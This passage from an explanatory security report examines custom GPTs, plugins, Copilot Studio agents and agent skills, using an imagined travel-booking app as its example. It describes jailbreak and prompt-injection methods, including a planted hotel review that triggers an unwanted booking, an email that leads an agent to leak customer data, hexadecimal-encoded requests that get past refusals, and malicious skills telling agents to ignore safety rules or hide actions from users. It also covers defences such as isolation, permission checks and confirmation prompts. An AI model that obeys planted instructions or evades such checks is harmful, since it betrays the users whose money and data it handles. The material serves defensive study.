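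Custom GPTs came with web search and image generation switched on, so nearly all of them could report the weather or draw a picture. Only three of the Coze apps could report the weather. The tasks an app can be made to do outside its purpose therefore depend partly on which tools the platform gives it by default, and a builder can limit them by switching some tools off.

Jailbreaks seem to depend more on the model. All the GPTs ran on the same model, and on 60% of them the same one of the five disguises worked while the other four failed. OpenAI could probably fix a weakness like that for every app at once.

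The 17 apps that carried out undisguised malicious requests were all on Coze and Poe. Zhang, Cui and colleagues suspect that the builders' instructions had weakened the model's safety rules. They tested this on their own apps and found that an instruction never to refuse a user could have that effect. A builder might well add such an instruction just to make an app more helpful. But Coze and Poe also offer many models, and some may refuse less often whatever the builder's instructions.

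The team tested downgrades on six open models, not on published apps. They wrote 2,790 pairs of test cases covering 28 situations. In each pair, one version was straightforward and the other contained misleading text. In one example, text planted in a CV made the model call the applicant the most qualified it had seen.

| Model | Cases in which misleading text produced a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9% |
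| Gemma-2-9B | 25.3% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 25.9% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% |

These are small, old models, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current app would fail. The results still show that an attacker can spoil an app's work without asking for anything forbidden.

### How far wording can go

Better instructions help, but by widely varying amounts. Zhang, Cui and colleagues took a public prompt that set no limits and improved it using the design of a better one, for example by adding explicit restrictions. They built an app from each version on all four platforms and repeated the procedure five times. The improved apps did between 5.3% and 80% fewer out-of-scope tasks. In the best case, on AgentBuilder, an app went from doing 15 of the 21 task types to doing 3. A 5.3% reduction is roughly a drop from 19 types to 18.

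As with secrecy wording, the result depended heavily on the model. The same restrictions were much less effective on Claude 3 Haiku, which the researchers used through Poe, than on Baidu's Wenxin. The travel agency should still write down its limits, which takes only a few minutes.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues don't report whether the improved apps also turned away more legitimate questions. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured both. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler, each with lists of what to answer and what to refuse. They then asked questions that belonged to the assistant's job and 3,351 exam questions that didn't. Finally, they had a model rewrite the exam questions so that they looked like part of the job. These are some of the results in English:

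| Model | On-topic questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best models of 2025 answered few disguised questions, and newer ones may answer fewer. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 8 in every 1,000, and those questions had gone through only one round of automatic rewriting. With further rewriting, Lei and colleagues got assistants running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer programming questions outside their purpose.

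Getting an app to answer one off-topic question can also make it more likely to answer the next. As a human resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered a disguised one.

Lei and colleagues also tried reminding the model after each question to concentrate on its system prompt. This raised Llama 3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still answered 98% of on-topic questions. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the reminder raised refusals from 37% to 94% but cut the share of on-topic questions answered from 97% to 57%. If the travel agency used the reminder with Gemini, its chatbot might turn away four in ten customers with ordinary questions about hotels. Only firms that run their own chatbots can add such a reminder.

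A language model gives every possible next token some probability, however small, and instructions can only shift those probabilities. Wording alone therefore can't reduce the probability of an answer outside the app's purpose to zero, as the definition of capability space requires. A very small probability might be good enough if users asked questions at random, but an attacker will look for the inputs that make it largest.

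Software outside the model can bring use outside an app's purpose much closer to zero. Twenty-seven of the 199 apps failed to answer simple general questions, such as how many seasons there are in a year, and these apps rarely did tasks outside their own category. One was an IQ test that asked every user the same ten questions. Another produced a picture whatever the user typed. Others checked whether a question was on topic, but when the model did the checking, users could often get past it by changing how they worded the request.

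The agency could follow the IQ test's example by having customers choose a city and dates from menus, with the model writing only the hotel descriptions. Hardly anyone would then be able to make the app write an essay. But a customer also couldn't ask for somewhere quiet, near her sister's flat and with a bath, and handling requests like that is the main reason to have a chatbot.

### Who loses when an app goes off topic

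When a student gets an essay from the agency's custom GPT, it is hard to say who has been harmed. The conversation runs on the student's own ChatGPT account, so the agency pays nothing, and he could have asked ChatGPT directly. The agency's name might appear above a bad essay, but that would be little more than embarrassing. Upgrades therefore probably matter least on GPTs, even though GPTs had the worst upgrade result of the four platforms. The issue almost disappears with the new plugins, because a plugin works inside the user's ordinary chat, where writing essays is normal.

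A firm that runs a chatbot on its own account has more to lose, because it normally pays for every question and answer. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, developers found in 2026 that Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering bot, would also write code. One worked out how the bot exchanged messages with its server. Another, Rob Dezendorf, used this to connect the bot to a programming tool, so that people could code at Chipotle's expense. Chipotle soon changed its system to prevent this.

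The legal experts Gizmodo interviewed thought using the bot this way was unlikely to count as criminal hacking, since the bot was free and open to the public. One compared it to taking too many free samples in a shop. Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use, but a law professor said damages would be hard to quantify and the company's costs had hardly changed. She saw more legal risk in Dezendorf's published guide to doing the same with other companies' bots.

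Off-topic answers can do harm even when they cost almost nothing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant in clinical research software that should only answer questions about the software. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, even a correct answer could break regulations or professional rules.

Lei and colleagues think that harmless off-topic answers matter too, because an assistant that ignores one limit may ignore more important ones. This is plausible for limits that rely on the same kind of wording. But the GPT Store results suggest that the link is weak, since 49 of the 50 apps did various unrelated tasks and none did a malicious one when asked plainly. It seems better to call an off-topic answer a security failure only if it breaks a limit that someone actually set and leaves someone worse off. The Chipotle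 case narrowly meets that standard, but most of the GPTs' off-topic answers do not.

### Limits in a phone app's own code

A firm that pays for its own model has good reason to enforce limits with software, but that software must run where users can't change it. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) studied Android apps with built-in language models and found that many applied their limits on the phone itself. A phone's owner can take an app apart, alter it, or bypass it and send messages straight to the server.

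The researchers examined 181 apps by hand and got around at least one limit in 127 of them.

| Limit | Apps that had it | Apps where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Payment after some free questions | 115 | 95 |
| Maximum length of a question | 68 | 63 |
| Only part of the answer shown | 6 | 6 |
| Restricted topics | 46 | 28 |

The length limits failed because only the app's text box enforced them. In the other five apps the server checked the length too, and the limit held. Restricting users to partial answers also failed because the server sent the whole answer and the app just hid the rest until the user paid.

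Topic limits, which mostly relied on wording, failed in 61% of the apps that had them. Payment limits failed in 83% and length limits in 93%. A limit enforced in the wrong place can therefore be weaker than one that relies on wording. The comparison is rough, because the apps and attack methods differed.

One of the apps, which searched for flights and hotels, did much the same job as the invented agency's. Its instructions told the model to answer only travel questions and specifically to refuse programming ones. Yet it gave the researchers a brownie recipe when they simply asked, and it wrote a computer program once they claimed to need it for finding places to visit.

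Eleven of the 181 apps also exposed the credentials that the developer used to pay for the model, so anyone who found them could use the model for any purpose at the developer's expense. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which unrestricted use cost one app's developer about $259 a day.

They then built a tool, also called LM-Scout, that automatically looks for such faults and writes a program to exploit them. It succeeded on 120 of 2,950 apps, or 4%. The true share of vulnerable apps is probably much higher, because the tool usually failed when it couldn't reach the chat screen. When the researchers navigated to that screen by hand in 40 apps, the tool completed the remaining steps for 18.

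Most of these faults can be fixed by keeping the credentials and the system prompt on the developer's server and checking payment and length there too. Builders on platforms like ChatGPT get much of this automatically, since the platform runs the model and the builder never handles its credentials. After Ibrahim and colleagues contacted the affected developers, 16 apps became more secure. Many developers didn't reply or thought the problem was insignificant. One ignored the warning for several months, then asked for help after an attack cost them money.

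## How connected tools and actions are abused

The travel agency gave the app an action for booking rooms, so the app can make a hotel booking that nobody wanted. That would cost somebody much more money than an off-topic essay costs the agency.

### One action call, step by step

Suppose a customer asks the travel app to book two nights at a Lisbon hotel she has already chosen. On a custom GPT, the request goes through these steps:

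| Step | What happens | Who can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The agency supplies a schema, a structured file that lists the server to call, what the booking action does and what details it needs | A dishonest builder |
| Choice | The model decides whether to use the action | Anyone whose text is in the conversation |
| Arguments | The model fills in the hotel, the dates and the guest's name | Anyone whose text is in the conversation |
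| Credentials | ChatGPT attaches proof that the request may use the booking server | Normally nobody, unless the sign-in process has a flaw |
| Request | ChatGPT may ask the customer for approval, then contacts the server | The builder, who influences whether ChatGPT asks |
| Reply | The server answers, and ChatGPT adds the answer to the conversation | Whoever runs the server or wrote any text it returns |

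The model's only information about an action is its description. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* tells builders not to write descriptions that push the model to use an action when the user hasn't asked for that kind of service. Such descriptions matter more with plugins, because one chat can contain descriptions from several builders. A dishonest builder could describe their tool as the right one for every question about hotels. OpenAI forbids builders of published plugins from writing descriptions that try to influence the model's choice between competing tools.

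OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* lists three options for an action's credentials: none, an API key that the builder enters once, or OAuth, a standard that lets each customer sign in to her own account with the outside service. OpenAI's *GPT Action authentication* says the company encrypts stored API keys. This protects the key from theft, but an attacker can use the key without stealing it if he gets the model to write a booking request, because ChatGPT will attach the key.

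Approval depends partly on a setting in the schema. If the builder marks an action as "consequential", ChatGPT requires the user's approval every time. OpenAI's example is booking and paying for a hotel room. If the builder marks the action as not consequential, the user gets an "always allow" button. If the builder leaves the setting out, ChatGPT treats ordinary requests to fetch data as not consequential and everything else as consequential. The agency's booking action is therefore fairly safe by default, but the agency could mark it as not consequential to save its customers a click. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, a builder reports that this worked for a type of request that normally needs confirmation.

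A connected tool's reply can be almost 100,000 characters long. OpenAI advises builders to return raw data and let the model write the answer. Raw data about a hotel may include reviews by strangers, and the model reads these in the same stream of text as the customer's request.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The travel app could easily become one, because it can change records in the agency's booking system, which customers can't do directly, and it decides what to change by reading what they write.

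Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test of almost the same app. Tenable, a security company, built a travel agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making business assistants without code, and gave it invented customers and card details. The agent could create, look up and change reservations, and its instructions restricted what it should do.

Tenable had chosen a lookup action that fetches one record at a time, expecting this to limit each customer to viewing one reservation. But when a tester asked for three reservations by number, the agent ran the action three times and returned the card details for all of them. The tester also got the agent to cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, because the action for changing the dates and number of guests could also change the price.

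Copilot Studio worked as designed here. Tenable had set up the agent incorrectly, so the test can't show how many real agents have the same problem. The mistake is easy to make because "one record at a time" only limits what each call returns, but it can be misread as a limit on what a customer can see. The travel agency could avoid both problems by having its server check who owns a reservation and ignore any price the app sends.

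How well the server can check ownership depends on the credentials. If the app uses a single API key for all requests, the server needs some other way to tell customers apart. With OAuth, each request carries the permission of a particular customer, so the server can refuse to show her anyone else's reservation.

OAuth helps much less when the customer is the victim. If text on a web page tricks the app into booking a room in her name, the request carries her own valid permission.

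### Tool misuse in popular GPTs

Wu and colleagues consider an attacker who can do one of three things: type to the app, control outside content that it reads, such as a web page, or control a file that it consults. To compare these attacks, they tried to get popular GPTs to misuse three built-in tools to generate a violent picture, list the main folders of the computer that runs the app's code, and find and summarise an erotic story.

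| Where the request appeared | Image generation (48 apps) | Running code (40 apps) | Web search (65 apps) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed in the chat, without disguise | 33.3% | 37.5% | 47.7% | 40.5% |
| In outside content | 91.7% | 97.5% | 89.2% | 92.2% |
| In a planted file | 95.8% | 97.5% | 93.8% | 95.4% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the apps' defences are weaker against instructions that don't come from the user. But in the tests with outside content and files, the testers told the app to follow the instructions it found there. An attacker who plants text on a hotel's web page would have no one to tell the customer's app to follow it.

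The researchers could also plant text more easily than a real attacker could. Their outside content was text in a program, such as a code editor, that they had connected to ChatGPT's desktop app. They treated user-uploaded files as equivalent to the builder's knowledge files because GPTs store both in the same folder. A stranger can't normally add a file to the agency's app or a customer's chat.

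The counting also favoured the attacker. The researchers tried each attack three times and counted it as successful if it worked at least once. The 92.2% therefore means that between about 31% and 92.2% of individual attempts succeeded, depending on how often each successful attack worked.

The large gap between typed and planted requests is partly due to the plain wording of the typed ones. When rewritten in hexadecimal, typed requests succeeded in 69 of the 91 cases where the plain versions had failed, raising the total from 62 to at least 131 out of 153, or 86%. For web search, the total reaches 100%, higher than for either kind of planted text.

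The figures support the narrower conclusion that custom GPTs in 2025 often carried out a forbidden request from a document when they would have refused the same words in the chat. This is mainly a weakness in the model's safety rules. The figures don't measure how often a hotel review would cause an unwanted booking, because the researchers didn't test innocent users or use any actions that builders had added.

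Wu and colleagues also tested copies of some of the GPTs with added protective instructions to check the user's intent before using a tool, check the result afterwards, and never carry out instructions from files or outside content. Attacks through outside content then succeeded 14% to 19% of the time, depending on the tool, and attacks through files succeeded at most 12.5% of the time. This was a fairly direct test of whether the app would obey the new instructions, because the attacks requested exactly what they prohibited. However, an app that followed them strictly would also ignore harmless requests in a customer's own files.

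### From a hotel review to an unwanted booking

Now suppose a dishonest hotel owner in Lisbon wants the travel app to send him more guests. An attack could go like this:

1. He posts a review of his own hotel and includes an instruction for AI assistants to book a room there. He may know what details the booking action needs, because apps readily describe their tools to anyone who asks.
2. A customer tells the app she will be in Lisbon for two nights in May and asks which of three hotels is the quietest.
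3. The app looks up reviews of the hotels, and the software adds them to the conversation, including the planted instruction.
4. The model should treat the instruction as part of a review. If it follows it instead, it writes a booking request, using the dates the customer mentioned.
5. ChatGPT checks whether it needs her approval. With the default setting, it asks her to confirm a booking she never requested, and she can refuse. If the agency has marked the action as not consequential and she has previously chosen "always allow", the request goes straight through.
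6. The booking server receives a complete request with valid credentials and reserves the room.

Only the fourth step requires the model to make a mistake. The agency can greatly reduce the risk by leaving confirmation on, but this works less well if the customer wants to book something. Suppose she has chosen another hotel, and the planted text makes the model put the dishonest owner's hotel in the request. She expects a confirmation message, so she might approve it without noticing the change.

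It would be safer for the server to hold the room and send the customer to the agency's own website to check the details and pay. OpenAI already tells builders of published plugins to handle purchases this way. It also requires them to label tools that change something or send data elsewhere, so that ChatGPT can ask for confirmation. OpenAI reports that wrong or missing labels are a common reason for rejecting a plugin.

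### Copilot Studio agents that answer strangers

Some business assistants start work without a user present, so nobody is there to refuse a suspicious request. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a test in which the security company Zenity copied a flagship example of Copilot Studio, a customer-service agent built by the consultancy McKinsey. An email containing a prompt injection made the copy reply to the sender with customer data.

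Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* criticises McKinsey for letting any incoming email start its agent, and warns that any untrusted source connected to an agent can carry a prompt injection. Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft in February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical and fixed it within two months, according to an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance. Zenity's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a filter for injected prompts.

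Capsule Security found that attackers could use public forms to extract company data from agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Microsoft and Salesforce both issued patches. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an official record from January, probably describes the Microsoft flaw. It rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation.

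A company can limit this kind of leak without trying to recognise every injection. If an agent answers emails from strangers, the company can check that the sender's address is genuine and then have its database return only that sender's records. The agent might still follow a planted instruction, but it would have no other customer's data to send.

### Flaws in the connection itself

An attacker may not need to trick the model if the software that connects it to an outside service has a flaw. Carmel (2024), in *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites*, describes three flaws in the sign-in process for the original ChatGPT plugins. When a user connected an account, the outside service gave ChatGPT a secret code that worked much like a password. Each flaw involved a missing or weak check on this code:

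- ChatGPT didn't properly check that the user had started the installation herself. An attacker could send her a link that installed his plugin on her account, where it could receive her messages.
- PluginLab, a framework behind dozens of plugins, didn't check who was requesting a code. An attacker could take over a user's account with one of these plugins and, in one case, read her private files on GitHub, a site for storing programs. She didn't have to click anything.
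- Several plugins, including one from Kesem AI, didn't check where they were sending the code. An attacker could get a user's code if she clicked a link.

Carmel's team at Salt Labs found the ChatGPT flaw in June 2023 and published all three flaws in March 2024, after OpenAI, PluginLab and Kesem AI had fixed them. TechTarget reported that the researchers saw no evidence that anyone had exploited them. Carmel considered custom GPTs much safer than the old plugins, partly because ChatGPT did more to warn users when it sent data to an outside service. He hinted that custom GPTs had problems too.

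A flaw in custom GPT actions, made public in November 2025, put OpenAI itself at risk. The builder of an action supplies a web address, and OpenAI's servers call it. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI didn't check these addresses properly. Security engineer Jacob Krut found that a builder could make OpenAI's servers contact an internal service that outsiders can't reach.

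The internal service issued credentials for Azure, the Microsoft cloud platform OpenAI was using. Krut could have used them to access some of the infrastructure behind ChatGPT. OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and quickly patched it. *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* (Underhill, 2025) also reports the patch.

This type of flaw is called server-side request forgery, and it is another example of a confused deputy. OpenAI's server had access to an internal network, and a builder without that access could make the server use it on their behalf. The attack didn't require persuasive wording, so a model better at recognising prompt injection wouldn't have prevented it.

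LibreChat, software for running a ChatGPT-like service, had a similar flaw in its actions, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-66201 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The developers fixed it in version 0.8.1-rc2. But INCIBE's *CVE-2025-69222* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity agency, reports that actions in that version could still contact internal services, because the default settings didn't limit where they could connect.

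### Malicious skills in public directories

A dishonest builder can also attack users by publishing an app that seems useful. In *Opening A Pandora's Box*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2023) give the example of a custom GPT that corrects a tax form but secretly changes the user's Social Security number and sends their details elsewhere. They identified 26 possible attacks on or through custom GPTs and confirmed 19 of them at least partly. Users had little chance of noticing some of these, because ChatGPT showed only the domain name an action contacted. If an action contacted a harmful page on GitHub, for instance, the user would see only GitHub's domain name.

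Skills can do more damage when they run on the user's own computer. Programming agents such as Claude Code can run the scripts in a skill with all the user's permissions, so a malicious skill might read any file the user can. A custom GPT runs on OpenAI's servers and doesn't have this access.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched for malicious skills in two public directories. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three stages:

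1. Software searched the code and instructions for suspicious patterns, such as reading passwords or hiding commands, and flagged 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran these in isolated environments containing fake credentials and recorded what they did. Of the 4,287 skills, 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed that 157 were malicious.

This is about 0.16% of the skills. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that passed the first stage, and they stopped each run after 60 seconds, so they could have missed malicious skills that wait longer before acting.

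Other researchers have come up with very different numbers:

| Source | Where it looked | Malicious skills | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two directories, 98,380 skills | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | Seven directories, 150,108 skills | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Technical Report* | Mainly ClawHub, a public directory | 76 | Unknown |
| *MalSkillBench* | ClawHub | 703 | Unknown |
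| Cisco, cited in *SKILLLITE* | ClawHub | More than 800 | About 20% |

The 20% figure in *SKILLLITE* (2026) comes from Cisco and applies to one directory that attackers had flooded with malicious skills, so it can't be used as an estimate for skills in general. The count in *Technical Report* (2026) is low partly because the researchers had no time to review every skill their software flagged. They counted copies separately, and note that attackers often upload many malicious skills at once.

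A few attackers can therefore change the totals greatly. One was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found, mostly imitations of well-known brands. Without that attacker, the malicious share of skills in the directory would have been about 0.07% instead of 0.16%.

Automatic scanners give much higher figures. An earlier study flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, and Cisco's scanner rated 10.7% as critical. Liu and colleagues point out that neither study checked whether the suspicious code was malicious. A skill for the travel agency, for example, might read a password only to sign in to the booking server.

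Most of the malicious skills use old techniques. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 607 of its 703 skills (86.3%) asked the user or the agent to first install other software that the skill supposedly needed. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined 82 skills with a hidden harmful purpose and found that 34 of them installed malicious software. Many others stole passwords and keys. One sent the user's stock-market queries through the attacker's server, where the attacker could read them all.

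Some skills attack through their written instructions, which might tell the agent to ignore its safety rules or hide something from the user. An ordinary virus scanner may not recognise these instructions as harmful. Skills in Liu and colleagues' sample tended to steal data with code or manipulate the agent with text, but relatively few did both.

Directories can remove malicious skills but have trouble keeping them out. They removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported. However, *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 of its 400 malicious skills in three directories that already had security checks. An attacker can also republish a skill under another name, as *Technical Report* observed, so removing one copy may not work for long.

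None of these counts covers OpenAI's plugin directory. OpenAI verifies the identity of builders who submit plugins and reviews each one before publishing it, which should keep out some of the mass uploads seen on ClawHub. This review doesn't protect a customer who gets the travel agency's plugin as a ZIP file.

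## How sandboxes and permission checks work, and how they have failed

A model may follow a planted instruction, and a customer may unknowingly install a malicious skill. The harm either can do depends on the software around the model, which controls what an app can reach, when it must ask the customer for permission and where data can go. Each of these limits stops only certain attacks, and in 2026 researchers reported serious flaws in several of ChatGPT's.

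### Small permissions

Least privilege means giving each program only the access its job needs. If the travel agency's booking server lets the app only check prices and hold rooms, planted text can't make the app issue a refund, because the server offers no refund function. Least privilege can't prevent misuse of the access the app does need, so the app could still hold the wrong room.

Account authorisation, like the OAuth sign-in for actions, limits whose data an app can reach. An attacker who controls everything the model writes can use a customer's Gmail connection to reach her mailbox, but not anyone else's.

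Both limits weaken as she connects more services to the same chat. A hotel app and an email app may each be fairly harmless alone, but together they give the model private emails to read and an outside server to send them to.

### IsolateGPT: a separate model for each app

In the usual design, one model reads the descriptions of all the apps along with the conversation, so text from any app can affect how the model uses the others. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) tried to solve this by keeping the apps separate.

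This can cause trouble even without an attacker. In one test, a user booked a doctor's appointment through a health app, mentioning his recent heart surgery and requesting the most advanced service. He then asked a different app for a flight to Paris. The second app's description called for any personal information already on record, so the model gave it his medical history. The model also booked him into first class, apparently because he had requested the most advanced service for his doctor's appointment.

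IsolateGPT runs each app as a separate process with its own memory and its own copy of the model. A central program, the hub, handles all contact between them. If a user asks to email a report that is on her cloud drive, the process goes like this:

1. The hub receives the request and uses a language model to plan it. The plan names the email app as the main app and the cloud drive app as a helper.
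2. With the user's permission, the hub starts the email app and gives it the request and any data it needs.
3. The email app's model works out that it needs a file, but it can't contact the cloud drive app directly. With the user's permission, its software asks the hub for help, and the hub replies with the exact format that a request and its answer must follow.
4. The email app sends its request in that format. The hub compares it with the original plan and asks the user to approve it, with a warning if the plan didn't include such a request.
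5. The cloud drive app sends back the file, also through the hub and with the user's permission.
6. The email app asks the user to confirm before it sends the message, because she can't take an email back.

Ordinary software carries the messages between apps, so no model can act on a planted instruction along the way. The software drops any message in the wrong format, and a field that accepts only a date can't hold an instruction. Free text is harder to check automatically, which is the main reason for involving the user. The hub also hides which apps the user has installed, so a malicious app can't easily use that list to identify or target her.

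### What isolation stopped and what it cost

Wu, Roesner and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with a similar system that had no isolation, using GPT-4 for both. They ran 1,598 attacks in which one app tried to misuse another, steal its data or steal data stored by the system. The table combines their smaller categories.

| Attack | Number | Succeeded without isolation | Led to a permission request in IsolateGPT |
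|---|---|---|---|
| Making another app do harm | 510 | 23% | 6% |
| Stealing another app's data | 544 | 34% | 15% |
| Stealing data stored by the system | 544 | 3% | 2% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

The last two columns measure different things. In IsolateGPT, an attack that leads to a permission request succeeds only if the user agrees, so at most 7.6% of attacks could have succeeded. Even users who approved every request would therefore have been safer than users of the other system.

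All of the permission requests in this test carried a warning, but the test contained only attacks, so it didn't measure how often harmless requests trigger one. The hub warns about requests that don't fit its plan, and a legitimate app may sometimes need help that the plan didn't include. If harmless requests often carried the same warning, users would have good reason to ignore it.

IsolateGPT is designed to keep attacks from spreading between apps, not to stop an attack inside a single app. If the travel app reads a hotel review with a planted instruction, the app's model may still follow it and request the wrong room. Isolation keeps the instruction from reaching the customer's email app, and the final confirmation gives her a chance to notice the mistake.

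The two systems did equally well on ordinary tasks, but IsolateGPT was slower:

| Type of request | Number | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

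The IsolateGPT paper emphasises that the delay was under 30% for about three-quarters of the requests, but 62 of the 103 requests needed one app or none. The average time roughly doubled for requests involving several apps, where isolation matters most. IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run, calculated from a tenth of the requests.

These figures come from a prototype that ran an old model and started each app from scratch every time. A finished product could keep apps running and would probably be faster. But the researchers' software approved every permission request automatically, so the times don't include a user reading the requests.

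### Confirmation and fatigue

A confirmation prompt lets the customer refuse an unwanted booking, but she may not notice that the hotel has changed in a booking she expects. People who see many harmless prompts may also start to approve them without reading, which is known as confirmation fatigue.

In IsolateGPT, emailing one file could take up to five approvals: one to start the email app with the necessary data, three for its exchange with the cloud drive app, and one to send the message. To reduce the number of approvals, Wu, Roesner and colleagues designed the system so that it can check simple data such as dates without asking, and users can grant permission for a chosen period instead of approving each request.

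The study didn't test any of this on people, however, so it shows how often a warning would appear during an attack, but not how often a tired user would click through it. The strength of the protection depends heavily on how users respond. If they approved one in ten of the flagged requests, under 1% of all the attacks would have succeeded, but if they approved nine in ten, almost 7% could have.

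Standing permissions, such as the "always allow" button on some custom GPT actions, reduce fatigue by removing the check. IsolateGPT sensibly compromises by letting a user allow two apps to work together permanently while still requiring her to confirm anything irreversible, such as a purchase or an email.

The travel agency could apply the same rule by letting the app look up prices without asking, but having it always ask before it commits the customer's money. The confirmation request should show the hotel, dates and total price, because "Allow this action?" would look the same even if someone had changed the hotel. These details would make mistakes easier to spot, though they wouldn't settle whether a click amounts to informed consent.

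### Encrypted Prompt: permissions attached to each message

Asking the user isn't the only way to check an action. Chan (2025), in *Encrypted Prompt*, proposes attaching a list of permissions to each message she sends:

1. Her device works out what the app may do at that moment. This might depend on whether she has entered her password in the last five minutes.
2. The device adds these permissions to her message, along with a cryptographic key that helps the server detect any changes to them.
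3. The model reads the message and writes a request for an action.
4. The server compares the request with the permissions. It then carries out the action, refuses it or asks the user to verify it.

In Chan's example, a user asks for a chicken sandwich recipe from a cooking website. The page contains an instruction to email her password to an attacker, and the model tries to follow it. Her permissions cover reading web pages but not sending email, so the server blocks the email even though the model has failed completely.

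The word "encrypted" is a little misleading, since the aim is to stop anyone from altering the permissions, not to keep them secret. Chan says the method's only drawback is that the permissions have to be worked out on the user's device. This may be a bigger problem than it sounds if the user is the attacker, since LM-Scout often got around limits that ran on a phone. It is therefore safer for the server to make the final decision about anything valuable.

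The method's main limit, which Chan acknowledges, is that it can't stop misuse of a permission the user has already granted. If a customer asks the travel app to book a room, her message has to permit booking. A planted review could then make the model book a different hotel, and the server would allow it because booking is permitted.

More detailed permissions would narrow the gap. The server could accept a booking only for the hotel she chose on an ordinary web page, and only up to a price she set there. Chan also suggests rules about which actions may follow others. A rule against sending email after reading a web page would have stopped the attack in the recipe example, even if the user had permitted email. But it would also stop a customer from finding a hotel online and emailing the details to her sister.

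Chan supports the method mainly with worked examples, whereas IsolateGPT has measured results. The two would complement each other well, because isolation limits what can influence an app and attached permissions limit what the app can do afterwards.

### What ChatGPT's plugin controls guarantee

ChatGPT's plugins rely on several of these limits. OpenAI says that installing a plugin can't bypass the permissions set by an outside service or the user's workspace, and that the plugin can't use a connected service to reach content beyond what that connection allows. If a customer connects a work calendar that shows only her own appointments, installing the travel plugin doesn't reveal her colleagues' appointments.

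This guarantee is useful, but it covers each connection separately, so text from one service can still influence how the model uses another. IsolateGPT addresses this problem.

Organisations get more control, because administrators can restrict which connected services people use and which actions those services may take. On Enterprise and Edu plans, they can set different rules for different roles. Enterprise members can use plugins by default, but they can't upload them or create ones that connect to MCP servers unless an administrator allows it. These defaults should prevent many careless installations. But administrators can also install a plugin for everyone automatically, so one bad decision could affect the whole organisation.

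Disabling a connected service doesn't necessarily remove the plugin that used it, and skills that don't need the service may keep working. An administrator who finds a malicious instruction in a skill therefore has to remove the skill or plugin itself, not just disconnect the service.

Some plugins can also start work in response to an event, such as a reply in a discussion. OpenAI tells users to review the event, its conditions and the instructions when they set up the task. But the text that triggers the task may arrive much later, from somebody else, when the user isn't watching. This makes tight permissions more important. Zenity found a similar risk in Copilot Studio agents that answered emails from strangers.

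### Review before publication

Review can stop an obviously malicious app before anyone installs it. It is much less likely to catch an attack that starts only under certain conditions, and it can't rule out planted text that a legitimate app reads later.

Some plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which means OpenAI has reviewed them for quality, reliability and usefulness. OpenAI tells organisations that the badge doesn't replace their own privacy, security or vendor review, but a customer could easily read more into the word "verified".

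OpenAI automatically scans uploaded skills, and most become available immediately. Some get a "Needs Review" label, which means the user has to look at additional information before using them. Skills that appear to pose a risk get a "Blocked" label and don't run. OpenAI still expects users to review skills themselves, but few of the travel agency's customers could judge a script, so many would probably rely on the scan.

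Administrators can import a collection of plugins from GitHub and have ChatGPT update it every day. This delivers security fixes quickly, but it could also deliver a malicious change to a plugin that was harmless when the administrator reviewed it. Checking each change before it goes live would be safer, but it would take more work and delay fixes.

### Running code in a sandbox

If a malicious app gets through review, a sandbox can keep its code away from the user's computer and the platform's other machines. Blocking the sandbox's network connections should also stop the code from sending data out. Neither limit stops the code from misusing files inside the sandbox, and the app still needs a way to return its results.

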